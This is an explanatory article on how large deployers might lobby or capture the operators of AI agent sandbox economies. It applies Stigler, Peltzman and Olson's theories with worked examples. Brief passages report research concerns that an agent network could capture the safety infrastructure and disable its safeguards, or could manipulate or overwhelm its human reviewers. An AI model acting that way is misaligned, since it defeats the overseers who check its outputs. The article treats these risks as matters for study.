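# Lobbying and capture of the operators of AI agent economies

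## What is a sandbox agent economy, and who decides what may leave it?

A sandbox agent economy is a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, partly separated from the economy that people and ordinary companies use. An operator runs the sandbox and sets the rules for how much of the agents' earnings can be converted into money outside it. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed the idea in 2025, largely to keep failures in very fast automated markets from harming everyone else. This protection lasts only as long as the limits on what can leave, and the companies with the most value inside would gain the most from loosening them. Economists use the term "capture" for cases where the parties a rule-maker governs steer it to serve their interests instead of the interest it exists to serve. Nobody has yet observed this in an agent economy's operator, because no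 large agent economy has a known record of lobbying.

### From an agent's earnings to a bank account

Most AI agents today consist of a language model inside software that lets it work in a loop. The agent plans how to make progress on a task, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*). The deployer is the company or person who puts an agent into a sandbox and owns what the agent earns.

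A hypothetical accounting firm runs an agent that checks invoices for other companies' agents. Small agent marketplaces publish terms that show how the firm might be paid. A buyer's agent hires the invoice checker for a job priced at 100 credits, the marketplace's own unit of account. Under CrewHub's *developer agreement*, the firm would receive 90 credits for finishing the job and the marketplace would keep 10. If the job failed, the buyer would get the credits back. On the platform whose documentation includes the page *earnings and revenue*, the firm could withdraw its credits only after its wallet balance passed a minimum. CrewHub pays out monthly through the payment processor Stripe. Another marketplace, in its *Payout Terms and Conditions*, deducts a fee from each payout and allows three to five business days for a bank transfer. If all these terms applied at once, the firm could finish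 a job on the second of the month and receive the money five weeks later.

Until then the firm holds inside value, meaning the worth of its balances, assets and future earnings within the sandbox. Its agent's good ratings also count, since they bring in more jobs. The value of all this to the firm depends on the terms for taking it out. A deployer with a balance of $1 million and an exit fee of 10% can take out $900,000. If the operator halves the fee, the deployer can take out $950,000 without having produced anything new.

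Many agents never meet a gate like this. The payment protocol x402, for example, works without one. In a typical x402 payment, as described by Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, an agent asks for a paid resource, receives the price, and signs an authorisation. A go-between called a facilitator submits the authorisation to a blockchain and pays the network's fee. The seller then receives the payment directly, usually in USDC, a digital token that tracks the dollar. Similarly, agent wallets on the TON blockchain let the owner withdraw an agent's funds at any time, according to TON's documentation, *Agentic wallet contracts*.

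Other designs protect owners from their own agents by limiting what the agents can spend. *AESP* (2026) proposes running every payment through eight checks, including a limit per transaction, a list of allowed addresses and a review of first payments. Payments that fail a check go to the owner's phone or computer for approval. A withdrawal rule binds the owner as well as the agent, and the owner cannot switch it off, which would make it worth lobbying over.

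### Permeability

The term "sandbox economy" comes from *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which classifies agent economies by origin and permeability. An economy can be built intentionally, for a purpose such as safe experiment, or it can arise spontaneously as companies adopt agents. Permeability is the extent to which the agent economy and the outside economy can affect each other. A spontaneous and fully permeable sandbox is really just agents taking part in the existing economy. Tomašev and colleagues think current trends lead there, and they worry about contagion. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading set off a sudden collapse in share prices. A similar collapse in a permeable agent economy could spread to people who had never traded there.

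A fully impermeable sandbox "would be useless", they write, because agents have to deal with people and businesses that use ordinary money. They suggest a special currency for agents as a partial barrier, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary currencies. An operator therefore cannot avoid arguments about withdrawals by banning them permanently, and somebody has to choose the rule that governs the exchange.

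A separate currency does not by itself insulate an agent economy from the wider economy. Virtuals Protocol, a blockchain platform for agents, routes all trading in its agents' tokens through its own currency, VIRTUAL. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), Virtuals accounts for about 90% of the market value of 13 agent projects with listed tokens. But holders of a listed token can sell it on the open market, so the separation is weak.

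Tomašev and colleagues also call permeability a collective property, one that is "not under the control of any single actor". An operator sets the rule for withdrawals but only partly controls how much leaves the sandbox. It can cap the conversion of credits into dollars, but it has much less power over deployers who sell whole accounts to each other for cash or arrange payment somewhere else. The marketplace behind *Payout Terms and Conditions* openly allows outside payment. Buyers can pay some agents directly through x402, and the marketplace's payout fees don't apply to those payments. The withdrawal rule is therefore one strong influence on permeability among several. Changing overall permeability means solving a collective action problem, in which each member of a group gains from the others' restraint or effort without contributing any. Tomašev and colleagues give this as the reason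 a well-insulated sandbox is hard to build, and it would also make one hard to maintain.

### The leakage problem

In December 2025, most of the same researchers returned to the boundary in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the possibility that artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do any task that people routinely do, will first appear as a network of specialised agents rather than as one system. It proposes governing such a network through the market in which its agents trade. Market design is the first of four layers of defence, and its first component is insulation. Insulation separates the market from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and requires a person to verify code, financial transactions and messages before they take effect outside it.

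The difficulty with this is what they call the leakage problem. An agent market has economic value because it can affect the real world, but any channel through which it does so could also let a dangerous capability escape. Their main concern is AI capability rather than money, though financial transactions are among the outputs they want people to check. They doubt that human checks will suffice, because a capable system might manipulate the reviewers or send them more requests than they could read.

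The leakage problem also has a commercial side. If the market is valuable because it has a channel to the outside, then restricting that channel for safety makes the market less valuable to deployers. They will notice the restrictions each time they try to withdraw funds, but they won't see the crises that the restrictions prevented.

### What a withdrawal rule can look like

A withdrawal rule is any limit on turning value held inside the sandbox into money or goods outside it. The table lists the main kinds, which an operator can combine.

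| Rule | How it works | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | Limits how much a deployer can take out in a given period | A drain on the operator's reserves, or a large shock reaching outside markets all at once |
| Delay | Puts a waiting time between request and payment | Fraud and errors that surface only after a trade, and panic withdrawals |
| Fee | Takes a share of each withdrawal | Rapid movement in and out for speculation |
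| Approval | Requires a person or institution to consent before value leaves | Harmful transfers that fixed limits miss |
| Eligibility test | Opens withdrawal only to participants who prove who they are or meet some standard | Money laundering, fake identities, and agents with no accountable owner |

Versions of all five appear in the two DeepMind papers, though not always at the exit. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, discusses capping the exchange of community currencies, a kind of local money, at a fairly low limit. It also calls for automated systems to place temporary holds on suspicious accounts while gathering evidence. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes tiny taxes on dealings between agents, modeled on the "Tobin tax" that economists devised to calm fast financial trading. An exit fee would apply the same idea at the boundary. The paper also makes a verified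 legal identity for each agent's owner a condition of entry.

Approval and eligibility checks for AI agents have already reached ordinary finance. Singapore's central bank wants banks to check an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before the agent moves money, the payments news site PYMNTS reported in *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026). Hong Kong has begun to test ways of identifying agents that act for bank customers, according to PYMNTS's *Hong Kong Tests ‘Know Your Agent’ Controls in Payment Workflows* (2026). Private firms have simpler tests. Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use*, for example, require users to be adults and anyone who signs up for a company to have the authority to bind it.

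The rules differ in how much judgement they leave to the operator. A cap or a fee is a number that applies to everybody unless the operator writes an exception. With approval, the operator decides about a particular participant every time, so favouritism is harder to see.

### Who holds the gate

The operator is whoever sets and enforces these rules. It could be a company, an industry consortium, a public body or a voting protocol. Each needs different things to survive, and people who can supply or withhold those things can influence it. The needs described here are inferred from how such bodies support themselves elsewhere, since none has run a large agent economy for long.

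Companies run most of the agent marketplaces that exist. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched one in June 2026, where agents hire each other and settle payments on their own. The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026) adds that escrow contracts hold the payment for complex work until the agent delivers, while standard services charge per call. A company can act quickly and on its own authority. CrewHub, for example, reserves the right to remove any agent at its discretion. But a company that runs a marketplace depends on fees, and therefore on trade. If a handful of deployers bring in most of that trade, the company cannot easily afford to lose one.

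A consortium would fall under what Reid and colleagues call federated governance, where several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules and none can control the whole. It depends on its members, who would often be deployers themselves, to fund it and to keep following the common rules. Similar industry bodies already write standards for agents and their payments, although writing a standard is very different from controlling withdrawals.

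Public bodies have legal authority and do not need trading fees. They need a mandate, a budget and continued political support, and when they run voluntary trials they also need companies to take part. Hong Kong's regulators are the nearest example. Cheng (2026), in *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox*, reports that 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners will test 36 uses of agents, in areas such as risk management and fraud prevention. The regulators use "sandbox" to mean a supervised trial of new products, in this case agents that work for banks. They have not created a market in which agents trade with each other.

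In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a voting protocol replaces the management. Participants vote on changes to the rules, and programs on a blockchain carry out the result. A DAO survives only while people hold its tokens and use its market. If votes are allocated by token holdings, the largest holders together are the operator, so they do not have to lobby it.

### A danger without a model

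The safeguards proposed in *Distributional AGI Safety* need some central infrastructure to enforce them, which makes that infrastructure a target for capture (section 3.4.6). Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful human interests could take it over, as could the network of agents itself if it became generally intelligent. Either could then disable or bypass the safeguards, or turn them into weapons. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for "socio-technical solutions" to keep the governors "accountable and incorruptible".

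The two-paragraph section does not discuss which human interests would find capture worth the effort, how they would share the cost, what rule they would ask for first, or why an operator would give in. Another section recommends extra checks on any company or group of agents that gathers outsized power and computing resources. Those checks would help identify who might attempt capture, but a large deployer may only want a higher cap, not control of the infrastructure. The leakage problem gives deployers a motive to ask for a higher cap, but the paper does not connect leakage to capture.

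### What exists in late 2026

Agents do pay each other, in very small amounts. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 11.64 million x402 payments over 30 days on Base, a blockchain that carries much of this traffic. The payments totaled $639,049, or about five and a half cents each, and went from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. Even these figures overstate the market. Ling and colleagues examined 280 days of x402 payments on Base up to June 2026, worth $44.1 million, and traced who had funded the wallets on each side. About 85% of the payments either went in closed loops or stayed within a cluster of linked wallets. Ling and colleagues could show that only $187,861 reached a service they could name, and they put independent demand at no more than $20.3 million. Because facilitators cover the network's fees, anyone can fake activity by generating payments at almost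 no cost.

A more recent figure is consistent with this. On 5 December 2026, AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* valued the previous 30 days' use of 97,660 agent services at $87,487. The site multiplies calls by list prices, so the figure does not measure money received.

The platforms are immature. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), an analysis of the agent platform Agentverse, found a working payment system and rudimentary reputation scores, but no lending, no insurance and no mechanism for discovering prices. Large, lasting balances are unlikely to build up in such markets.

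Some small marketplaces do have binding withdrawal rules, such as minimum balances, payout dates and fees. These are ordinary commercial terms, and nothing suggests they were meant to shield the outside economy. No known agent economy of any size has a withdrawal rule designed for that purpose. Commercial development is moving the other way. In September 2026 Ant International, a payments company, introduced a business account from which agents can move money under set permissions (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts*, 2026). *Distributional AGI Safety* concerns a future large-scale network, not the present one.

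The capture of a sandbox operator is therefore a prediction that depends on two conditions. Somebody would first have to build a sandbox with a real barrier at its edge, and a few deployers would then have to accumulate enough inside it to care about the barrier. The reasons to expect those deployers to organise come from theories of regulation and collective action, and from the record of older gatekeepers such as app stores and financial regulators.

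## What is capture, and why did Stigler expect it?

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His is the best-known argument against the view, which most economists held for much of the twentieth century, that governments regulate industries to correct market failures such as monopoly. The phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in the paper, yet almost every serious discussion of capture since then has cited it, according to Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

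Stigler treated a favourable rule as a product that an industry buys from a political party. The public bears most of the cost without noticing.

### What an industry buys, and how it pays

A government can force people to pay or obey, which no company can do. Stigler listed four ways an industry might use that power. It can ask for money, as U.S. airlines did when they collected $1.5 billion in air-mail subsidies up to 1968. It can ask the government to keep out new competitors. It can ask the government to act against rival products or help products that people buy alongside its own. Butter producers, for example, would like less margarine and more bread. Finally, it can ask the government to fix prices so that its firms stop undercutting each other.

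Cash seems the simplest of these, but newcomers would claim a share of it, so Stigler expected industries to prefer barriers to entry. His example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. By his figures, the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery. In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), the legal scholar Richard Posner doubted this explanation because the government could have limited the payment to existing companies.

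In return, a political party wants votes and resources, including campaign contributions, help with fund-raising and jobs for party workers. Stigler suspected that so many politicians are lawyers because any business can reward a congressman who is a lawyer by hiring his firm, but would have to bribe one who is a doctor.

Stigler then had to explain why voters put up with the arrangement, since he thought an informed public would reject the oil quota in a direct vote. Voters almost never get to vote on a single policy. A traveller who pays for a train or plane ticket has a reason to compare the two. A voter has less reason to study a policy, because elections come every few years, parties take positions on hundreds of issues, and a single vote hardly affects the result. Suppose a rule takes $5 from each of 10 million households and gives the $50 million to five companies. Each company has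 $10 million at stake, while a household would spend more than $5 worth of time just finding out about the rule. A politician who blocks the rule will therefore face determined opposition from the companies and gain few supporters among the households.

The five companies still have to share the cost of lobbying, and each would prefer the others to pay. Stigler took this problem from the economist Mancur Olson and did not solve it. He only conjectured that more concentrated industries can invest more in a campaign.

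Stigler argued that even a successful industry does not get everything it wants. Public procedures are slow and costly, and they give outsiders a say, such as small towns that demand their own television channels. Small firms also do better in politics than in the market, because they have votes. Under the oil quota, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily oil consumption and the largest only 3.8%.

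### Trucks and licences

Stigler tested the theory on two kinds of American state law. The first was the limit on truck weights in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railroads. He used three variables to explain each state's limit. Farmers wanted heavy trucks, so he counted trucks per 1,000 people in the farm population. Railroads feared trucks mainly on short routes, so he used the average length of a railroad haul. Heavy trucks damage poor roads, so he included the share of highways with a good surface.

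All three variables were statistically significant and had the effects he expected. Weight limits were higher in states where farmers owned more trucks, railroad hauls were longer and roads were better. Rules in Texas and Louisiana were more direct evidence. Both states limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

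The second test concerned licences for occupations such as barbers, dentists and embalmers. A licence keeps out competitors, so Stigler expected politically stronger occupations to get licensing laws earlier. He measured strength by an occupation's share of the state's workforce and by the fraction of its members who lived in large cities, where they could organise more easily. The results were weak. Nine coefficients were significant and had the expected sign, but more than half were not significant. When he pooled the occupations, those with more of their members in large cities tended to be licensed earlier, but the size of the occupation had no clear effect. Some of his data also came from the wrong years. For example, he used the number of barbers in 1930, although 14 states had begun to license them by 1910.

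Neither test rules out the explanation that Stigler wanted to replace. As Carrigan and Coglianese point out, railroad hauls may be longer in thinly populated states, where heavy trucks also endanger fewer people. A legislature that cared only about safety could have set the same limits. Licensing may likewise have come first to cities because customers there most needed protection from bad practitioners. The different limits in Texas and Louisiana are harder to explain by safety, but two states are limited evidence for a general theory.

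Posner knew of only three studies that had tested Stigler's theory rather than the looser idea that interest groups influence policy, and he thought only the truck study clearly supported it. He also complained that researchers chose industries that already looked like good examples. He thought the theory was still a list of factors that might help an industry, and that almost any outcome could fit it.

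### Why a regulator stops short

Stigler's paper has no formal model of the bargain. His former student Sam Peltzman supplied one. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, assumed that a regulator wants the largest possible majority in its favour, and wrote that majority as

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

- M is the regulator's majority, or support minus opposition.
- N is the number of potential voters, and n is the number who benefit from the rule. The remaining N − n pay for it.
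- f is the net probability that a beneficiary supports the regulator.
- h is the net probability that a payer opposes the regulator.

In an invented case, 50 of 1,000 voters benefit from a rule and the other 950 pay for it. If 80% of the beneficiaries support the regulator (f = 0.8) and 2% of the payers oppose it (h = 0.02), the regulator gains 40 supporters and 19 opponents, a majority of 21. A more generous rule might raise f to 0.9 but also provoke more of the payers, raising h to 0.05. The regulator would then have 45 supporters and 47.5 opponents, so it would have done better to stop at the first rule.

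The general result comes from asking how support and opposition change with the money at stake. Each beneficiary's net gain is g = (T − K − C)/n, where T is the total transfer, K is what the group spends on calming opposition, and C is the cost of organising the group. The money for T comes from a tax at rate t on each payer's wealth, B. The "tax" may be a higher price. B shrinks as t rises, because people avoid whatever has become more expensive. Each payer contributes R = t·B, and the regulator's majority is largest where

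f′·R′ = h′

Here f′ is the increase in f when each beneficiary gains one more dollar, and R′ and h′ are the increases in R and h when t rises slightly. The left side is the support that a slightly higher tax would gain, and the right side is the opposition it would provoke. Payers dislike a higher tax, so h′ is positive, and R′ must be positive too. The regulator therefore stops while a higher tax would still raise more money for the favoured group. If payers did not react at all, h′ would be zero, and the regulator would increase the tax until it raised as much money as possible.

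For an industry that wants high prices, this means a price below the one a monopolist would charge. Peltzman also showed that a regulator can gain by treating members of the same group differently. It may subsidise prices for some consumers to reduce opposition, or tax some producers. Peltzman thus replaced Stigler's single winner with a coalition, although a small, well-organised group still tends to get the best terms.

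The economist Gary Becker added the effect of waste in a 1983 article, *A Theory of Competition among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*. Few rules transfer money without wasting some of it. If payers lose $1.50 rather than $1.05 for every dollar that reaches the beneficiaries, the payers have more reason to fight the rule and the beneficiaries have less to fight for. Becker concluded that wasteful policies meet more resistance, so groups that seek favours should do better with methods that waste less. Posner had already noted that some studies found regulations whose waste looked large compared with what the favoured group received, which is a difficulty for any theory of this kind.

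### Industries that lost

Events within a few years cast doubt on Stigler's "as a rule". During the 1970s the United States adopted extensive environmental, safety and consumer regulation that the affected industries opposed. In the late 1970s and early 1980s it dismantled many of the controls on airlines and trucking that had protected established firms. Carrigan and Coglianese also criticise Stigler for treating legislators and agency officials as one body, although they face different incentives, and for leaving out officials who believe in their agency's mission. They add that he was more careful than his famous sentence suggests, since he wrote elsewhere in the paper that large industries do not always get what they want.

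Peltzman saw one of these reversals firsthand and describes it in an essay for *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a 2021 collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues. In 1970–71 he worked on a White House plan to deregulate railroads and trucking. Truckers and their union lobbied against it, while the railroads and shippers who stood to gain did little. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, warned that many members feared the truckers, and the plan failed. A few years later, with inflation high and the government covering a bankrupt railroad's losses, President Ford made the same reform a priority. It became law within five years, and by then the truckers' lobby had largely collapsed. Peltzman's explanation is that the old rules had become too much of a burden for politicians to keep defending.

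Peltzman now distinguishes how a regulation is created from how it operates. He writes that industries often resist new rules but usually play a prominent part in how a rule works once it exists. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms, which aimed to make banks safer but cost so much to comply with that many small banks left the market. This narrower version of the theory suits a sandbox well, because deployers would not have asked for the withdrawal rule but would have a chance to shape it later, as the operator applies and revises it.

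The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a way to predict which rules are vulnerable to capture. He sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs each fall on a few people or on many. The sandbox examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Wilson's type | Who gains | Who pays | Example in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client politics | A few | Many | A higher withdrawal cap for five deployers, which leaves everyone else with more risk |
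| Entrepreneurial politics | Many | A few | A strict cap on the largest balances to protect the outside economy |
| Interest-group politics | A few | A few | A dispute between large deployers and payment companies over who covers fraud losses |
| Majoritarian politics | Many | Many | A small exit fee on everyone to build up a reserve |

Stigler's theory describes client politics, and Kiesling's *What is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a definition that treats capture and client politics as synonyms. The environmental laws of the 1970s were closer to entrepreneurial politics, in which somebody rouses a large public against a small group, often after a scandal or disaster. A strict withdrawal cap would need the same kind of push. Loosening it for a few deployers would be client politics, and could happen quietly after the public had lost interest.

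### What counts as proof

Anyone who dislikes a regulator's decision can call it capture. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss tried to set a stricter standard. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a process, or its result, in which an industry consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The industry must do this by its own intent and action. To prove capture, a researcher has to:

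- state what the public interest is, in a form that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry;
- show that the industry meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

This standard rules out Stigler's own method, which was to infer the purpose of a regulation from who gains by it. That method is unreliable because an industry can also gain through a regulator's mistake, by coincidence, or as a side effect of a good rule. Evidence of a motive is not enough either. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, because it would come to see things the railroads' way as it aged. Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss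 reply that it shows only what one interested observer predicted.

By their account, the airline regulator that Congress abolished after deregulation comes closest to meeting all the conditions, but even there the evidence that the airlines caused the policy is incomplete. They acknowledge that a standard this high will miss some real cases. Private deals leave few records, and an operator that is a company may leave fewer than a public agency, so a lack of proof is weak evidence that no capture has occurred.

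Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Capture is weak when special interests reduce the benefits of a regulation but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. It is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. They add a form that Stigler largely overlooked, "corrosive" capture, in which firms weaken a rule that restrains them. Stigler's truckers and barbers wanted rules against their competitors. A large deployer that wants a higher withdrawal cap is trying to loosen a rule that restrains it, which is closer to corrosive capture.

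### When lobbying informs

Some lobbying helps a rule-maker do its job. Suppose an operator holds every withdrawal for seven days to catch fraud, and a large deployer shows it records of 200,000 trades in which nearly all the fraud was detected within two days. If the records are accurate and typical, a shorter delay serves the operator's original purpose and saves everyone time. Adopting it would not be capture, even though the deployer lobbied for the change and profits from it.

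Informative lobbying looks much like capture to an outsider, because in both cases a deployer meets the operator, hands over documents and gets a rule it likes. The deployer with the most to gain from a change usually also has the most data about it. But informative lobbying changes the operator's mind by showing it a better way to reach its own goal, whereas capture leads it to serve a different goal. Some cases fall in between, such as when a deployer hands over accurate records but leaves out the month with the worst fraud.

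An honest rule-maker can also favour large firms when nobody has lobbied. Carpenter showed this with a mathematical model in 2004, and explains it in his essay for Lancieri and colleagues. A regulator learns about firms from their past conduct, so it knows most about the old and large ones and can reasonably approve their products faster, because it is less uncertain about them. Carpenter and his colleagues found that this model fitted the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration better than Stigler's theory did. A sandbox operator might likewise raise the cap for a deployer with three years of clean trades. Outsiders could begin to tell this from capture by checking whether a small deployer with an equally clean record gets the same cap.

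### From politicians to a company

Stigler wrote his theory about governments. A politician needs votes and money, while a company that runs a sandbox needs fees and trading volume. None of the studies above tests his argument on such a company, so applying it here is an inference.

Stigler's account of who has a reason to act applies almost unchanged to agent economies. If an operator halves a 10% exit fee, a deployer with $50 million inside gains $2.5 million and one with $500 gains $25. Only the first can justify hiring a lobbyist. But both want the lower fee, whereas in Stigler's examples a large group pays for what a small group receives. Small deployers are worse off when the operator gives large ones a selective exemption, meaning permission to withdraw on easier terms than everyone else. When the operator loosens the rule for all deployers, much of the harm may fall on people outside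 the sandbox, who become more exposed to a crash inside it.

Favourable rules are easier to buy from a company operator than from a politician. An industry has to turn its money into something a politician can lawfully accept, but a deployer pays the operator by trading and can openly ask for better terms in return for more business. Posner described a political system in which the government sells favourable rules to the industries that value them most. He argued that such a system would remove the problem of sharing the cost, because the government could make the whole industry contribute. An operator could do the same by adding the price to its fees.

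Small participants lose the protection that votes gave to small oil refiners. If 1,000 small deployers bring in 5% of the fees, a company has a financial reason to give them about 5% of its attention. But small deployers have better reasons than voters to stay informed. They see the exit fee each time they withdraw, and can respond by trading less, without waiting for an election. In Peltzman's terms, their reaction, h′, may be larger than that of voters, which would make the operator stop sooner. However, they can react only to changes they can see. A company usually has no duty to hold hearings or publish its reasons, so it could grant an exemption in a private contract.

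People outside the sandbox have even less influence. Under a government they are at least potential voters, so Peltzman's regulator has to take them into account. A company operator receives no fees from them and loses none when they object. Unless a court, a public regulator or bad publicity makes harming them expensive for the operator, their h′ is zero and the limit that Peltzman found disappears. Unlike a politician, though, the operator owns the sandbox, and a crisis that destroyed the market would also destroy its future fees. That should make it careful about risks to the sandbox, but much less careful about losses that fall entirely on others.

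The hardest part of the theory to apply to operators is the idea that they have strayed from a public interest. Stigler joked that blaming the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring railroads was like blaming a grocery chain for selling groceries. A company operator really is in business to sell, and better terms for large customers may be an ordinary volume discount. Carpenter suggests in a ProMarket article that government agencies can be judged against the purpose written into a law. A sandbox operator could be judged against its charter or licence in the same way, if that document committed the operator to protecting the outside economy. A deployer that got the operator to break that commitment would have captured the operator. If the operator has made no such commitment and no law imposes one, the same concession could do as much damage to the outside economy, but it would be hard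 to distinguish from normal pricing.

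## Why would a few large deployers organise when thousands of small participants do not?

The cost-sharing problem that Stigler left unsolved comes from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that rational people in a large group usually won't act together on a common interest, even when all of them would gain, though many scholars of his time assumed they would. If a lobby wins a tax cut for property owners, those who gave nothing save at the same rate as those who paid. Each owner would therefore rather let the others pay, and in a large group nobody notices one missing contribution.

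A group can escape this problem if one member has enough at stake. Let V be the group's total gain, C the cost of winning it, and F one member's share of the gain. That member receives F·V, and profits from paying the whole cost alone if

F·V > C, or equivalently F > C/V

Suppose the tax cut is worth $1 million to all the owners together and the campaign costs $100,000. An owner with 15% of the property saves $150,000 and has a reason to pay for the whole campaign, while an owner with 1% saves only $10,000 and does not. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain even by paying for everything, and "latent" if no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to the rest.

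### Five deployers against five million people

In a hypothetical sandbox that holds $1 billion, five large deployers have $120 million each and 100,000 small participants have $4,000 each. The operator is considering a looser withdrawal rule, which would benefit each holder by 5% of their balance. It would also make a crisis more likely, at an average cost of $300 to each small participant and $10 to each of 5 million people outside the sandbox. The five deployers watch the market closely enough to get out early, so in this example they bear none of that cost.

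| | Number | Gain each | Loss each | Net effect on each | Net effect on the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large deployers | 5 | $6 million | none | +$6 million | +$30 million |
| Small participants | 100,000 | $200 | $300 | −$100 | −$10 million |
| Outsiders | 5 million | none | $10 | −$10 | −$50 million |

The change produces $50 million in gains and $80 million in losses, so it leaves people $30 million worse off overall. Each of the five large deployers still has a reason to lobby for it, because each receives 12% of the gains, or $6 million. Any one of them could pay for a $4 million campaign alone and come out $2 million ahead. If the campaign cost $8 million, no deployer would pay for it alone, but two could split the bill and still keep $2 million each.

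The losers have a net $60 million at stake, twice as much as the deployers, and could match the $4 million campaign if each gave about 80 cents. But an outsider who gives $10 supplies one 400,000th of the budget. If that raises the chance of blocking the change by the same fraction, it saves the outsider a four-hundredth of a cent on average. Someone would also have to find these people and explain the rule to them, which at $1 a person would cost more than the deployers' whole campaign.

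Some small participants would probably even support the deployers, because the $200 is easier to notice than a $300 average over crises that might be years away.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

Olson wrote only that there is a "presumption" that a privileged group will act. A deployer that pays for the $4 million campaign keeps $2 million, while each of the other four keeps $6 million, so each would rather let another pay. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If the five decide once, simultaneously and without talking, and all reason alike, each pays with a probability of about 10%. There is then a one-in-three chance that at least one of the other four pays, so waiting is worth $2 million on average, the same as paying. There is about a 60% chance that nobody pays.

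Five companies that can call each other should do much better than this. The $8 million campaign may even be easier to sustain once two deployers have committed to it, because if either dropped out, the campaign would end and that deployer would lose $2 million.

Olson also expected small groups to buy less influence than would be best for the group. Suppose another $3 million of lobbying would win a further concession worth 1% of every balance. The five deployers would gain $6 million in total but only $1.2 million each, so none would pay for it alone. A member acting alone stops when its share of the extra gain just covers the extra cost, or F·(dV/dT) = dC/dT, where F is its share of the group's gain V, C is the cost and T is the amount of loosening. The group would do best to continue until dV/dT = dC/dT. Without an agreement to share costs, five deployers would therefore probably ask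 for less than a single deployer with $600 million would.

The largest member of a group tends to pay for the rest, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. If one deployer held $300 million and the other four $75 million each, the largest would gain $15 million from the looser rule and the others $3.75 million each. Only the largest would gain from funding the $4 million campaign alone, so the others could leave it to pay. It could not very credibly threaten to stop, since it would lose the most. Olson suggested that similar reasoning could help explain why large countries pay disproportionate shares of NATO's costs. The same reasoning implies that a sandbox with one dominant deployer is more likely to have a lobby than one whose large deployers are all the same size.

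### How large groups hold together

Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson explained this by selective incentives, which are rewards only for contributors or penalties only for non-contributors. Trade unions, for instance, have often relied on compulsory membership. He thought most large lobbies are by-products of organisations that people join for other reasons.

Small participants in a sandbox might join an association because it insures them against fraud, and the association could spend part of their fees on lobbying. People who have never used the sandbox have no similar service to draw them into an association, so they would fit Olson's description of "forgotten groups" who "suffer in silence".

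### When numbers win

Olson's claim that larger groups are less effective has drawn a lot of criticism. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Hardin*, the political scientist Russell Hardin objected that Olson had confused classifying groups by size with classifying them by whether they are privileged. In the example, the 100,005 participants who receive the 5% benefit form a privileged group because of just five of them. The losing side could be privileged too. If one of the outsiders were an insurer that expected to lose $10 million, it would have a reason to fund the opposition by itself.

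Oliver and Marwell (1988) argue in *Paradox of group size* that the effect of group size depends largely on whether a benefit costs more to provide to more people. Lobbying for a rule usually costs no more when the group is larger, and one of the additional members may be rich or keen enough to start the campaign.

Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, showed mathematically that larger groups can have the advantage. In their model, several groups compete for a decision, and each group's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total effort. Each person chooses an amount of effort, a, to maximise

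p·w − v(a)

Here p is the group's chance of winning, w is what the person receives if it wins, and v(a) is the cost of the effort. The result depends on how quickly effort becomes more expensive, which they measure by

α = a·v″(a)/v′(a)

α is the percentage by which the cost of one more unit of effort rises when effort rises by 1%. If α is 0, the hundredth unit costs as much as the first, as Olson assumed. If α is 1, the total cost grows with the square of effort, so one person who supplies 100 units bears a cost of 10,000, while 100 people who supply one unit each bear a total of 100.

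Esteban and Ray proved that when α is always above 1, larger groups win more often, even if members must divide the prize. When α is between 0 and 1, larger groups can still win more often if enough of the prize is "public", meaning that a member's benefit does not shrink as the group grows. A rule that gives everyone 5% of their balance is public in this sense.

In the five-deployer example, the result depends heavily on α. If α is 0, only the person with the most at stake on each side contributes, and the deployers have a better than 99.99% chance of winning in the model. If α is 1, the total stake on each side determines the odds, and those who stand to lose win 59% of the time.

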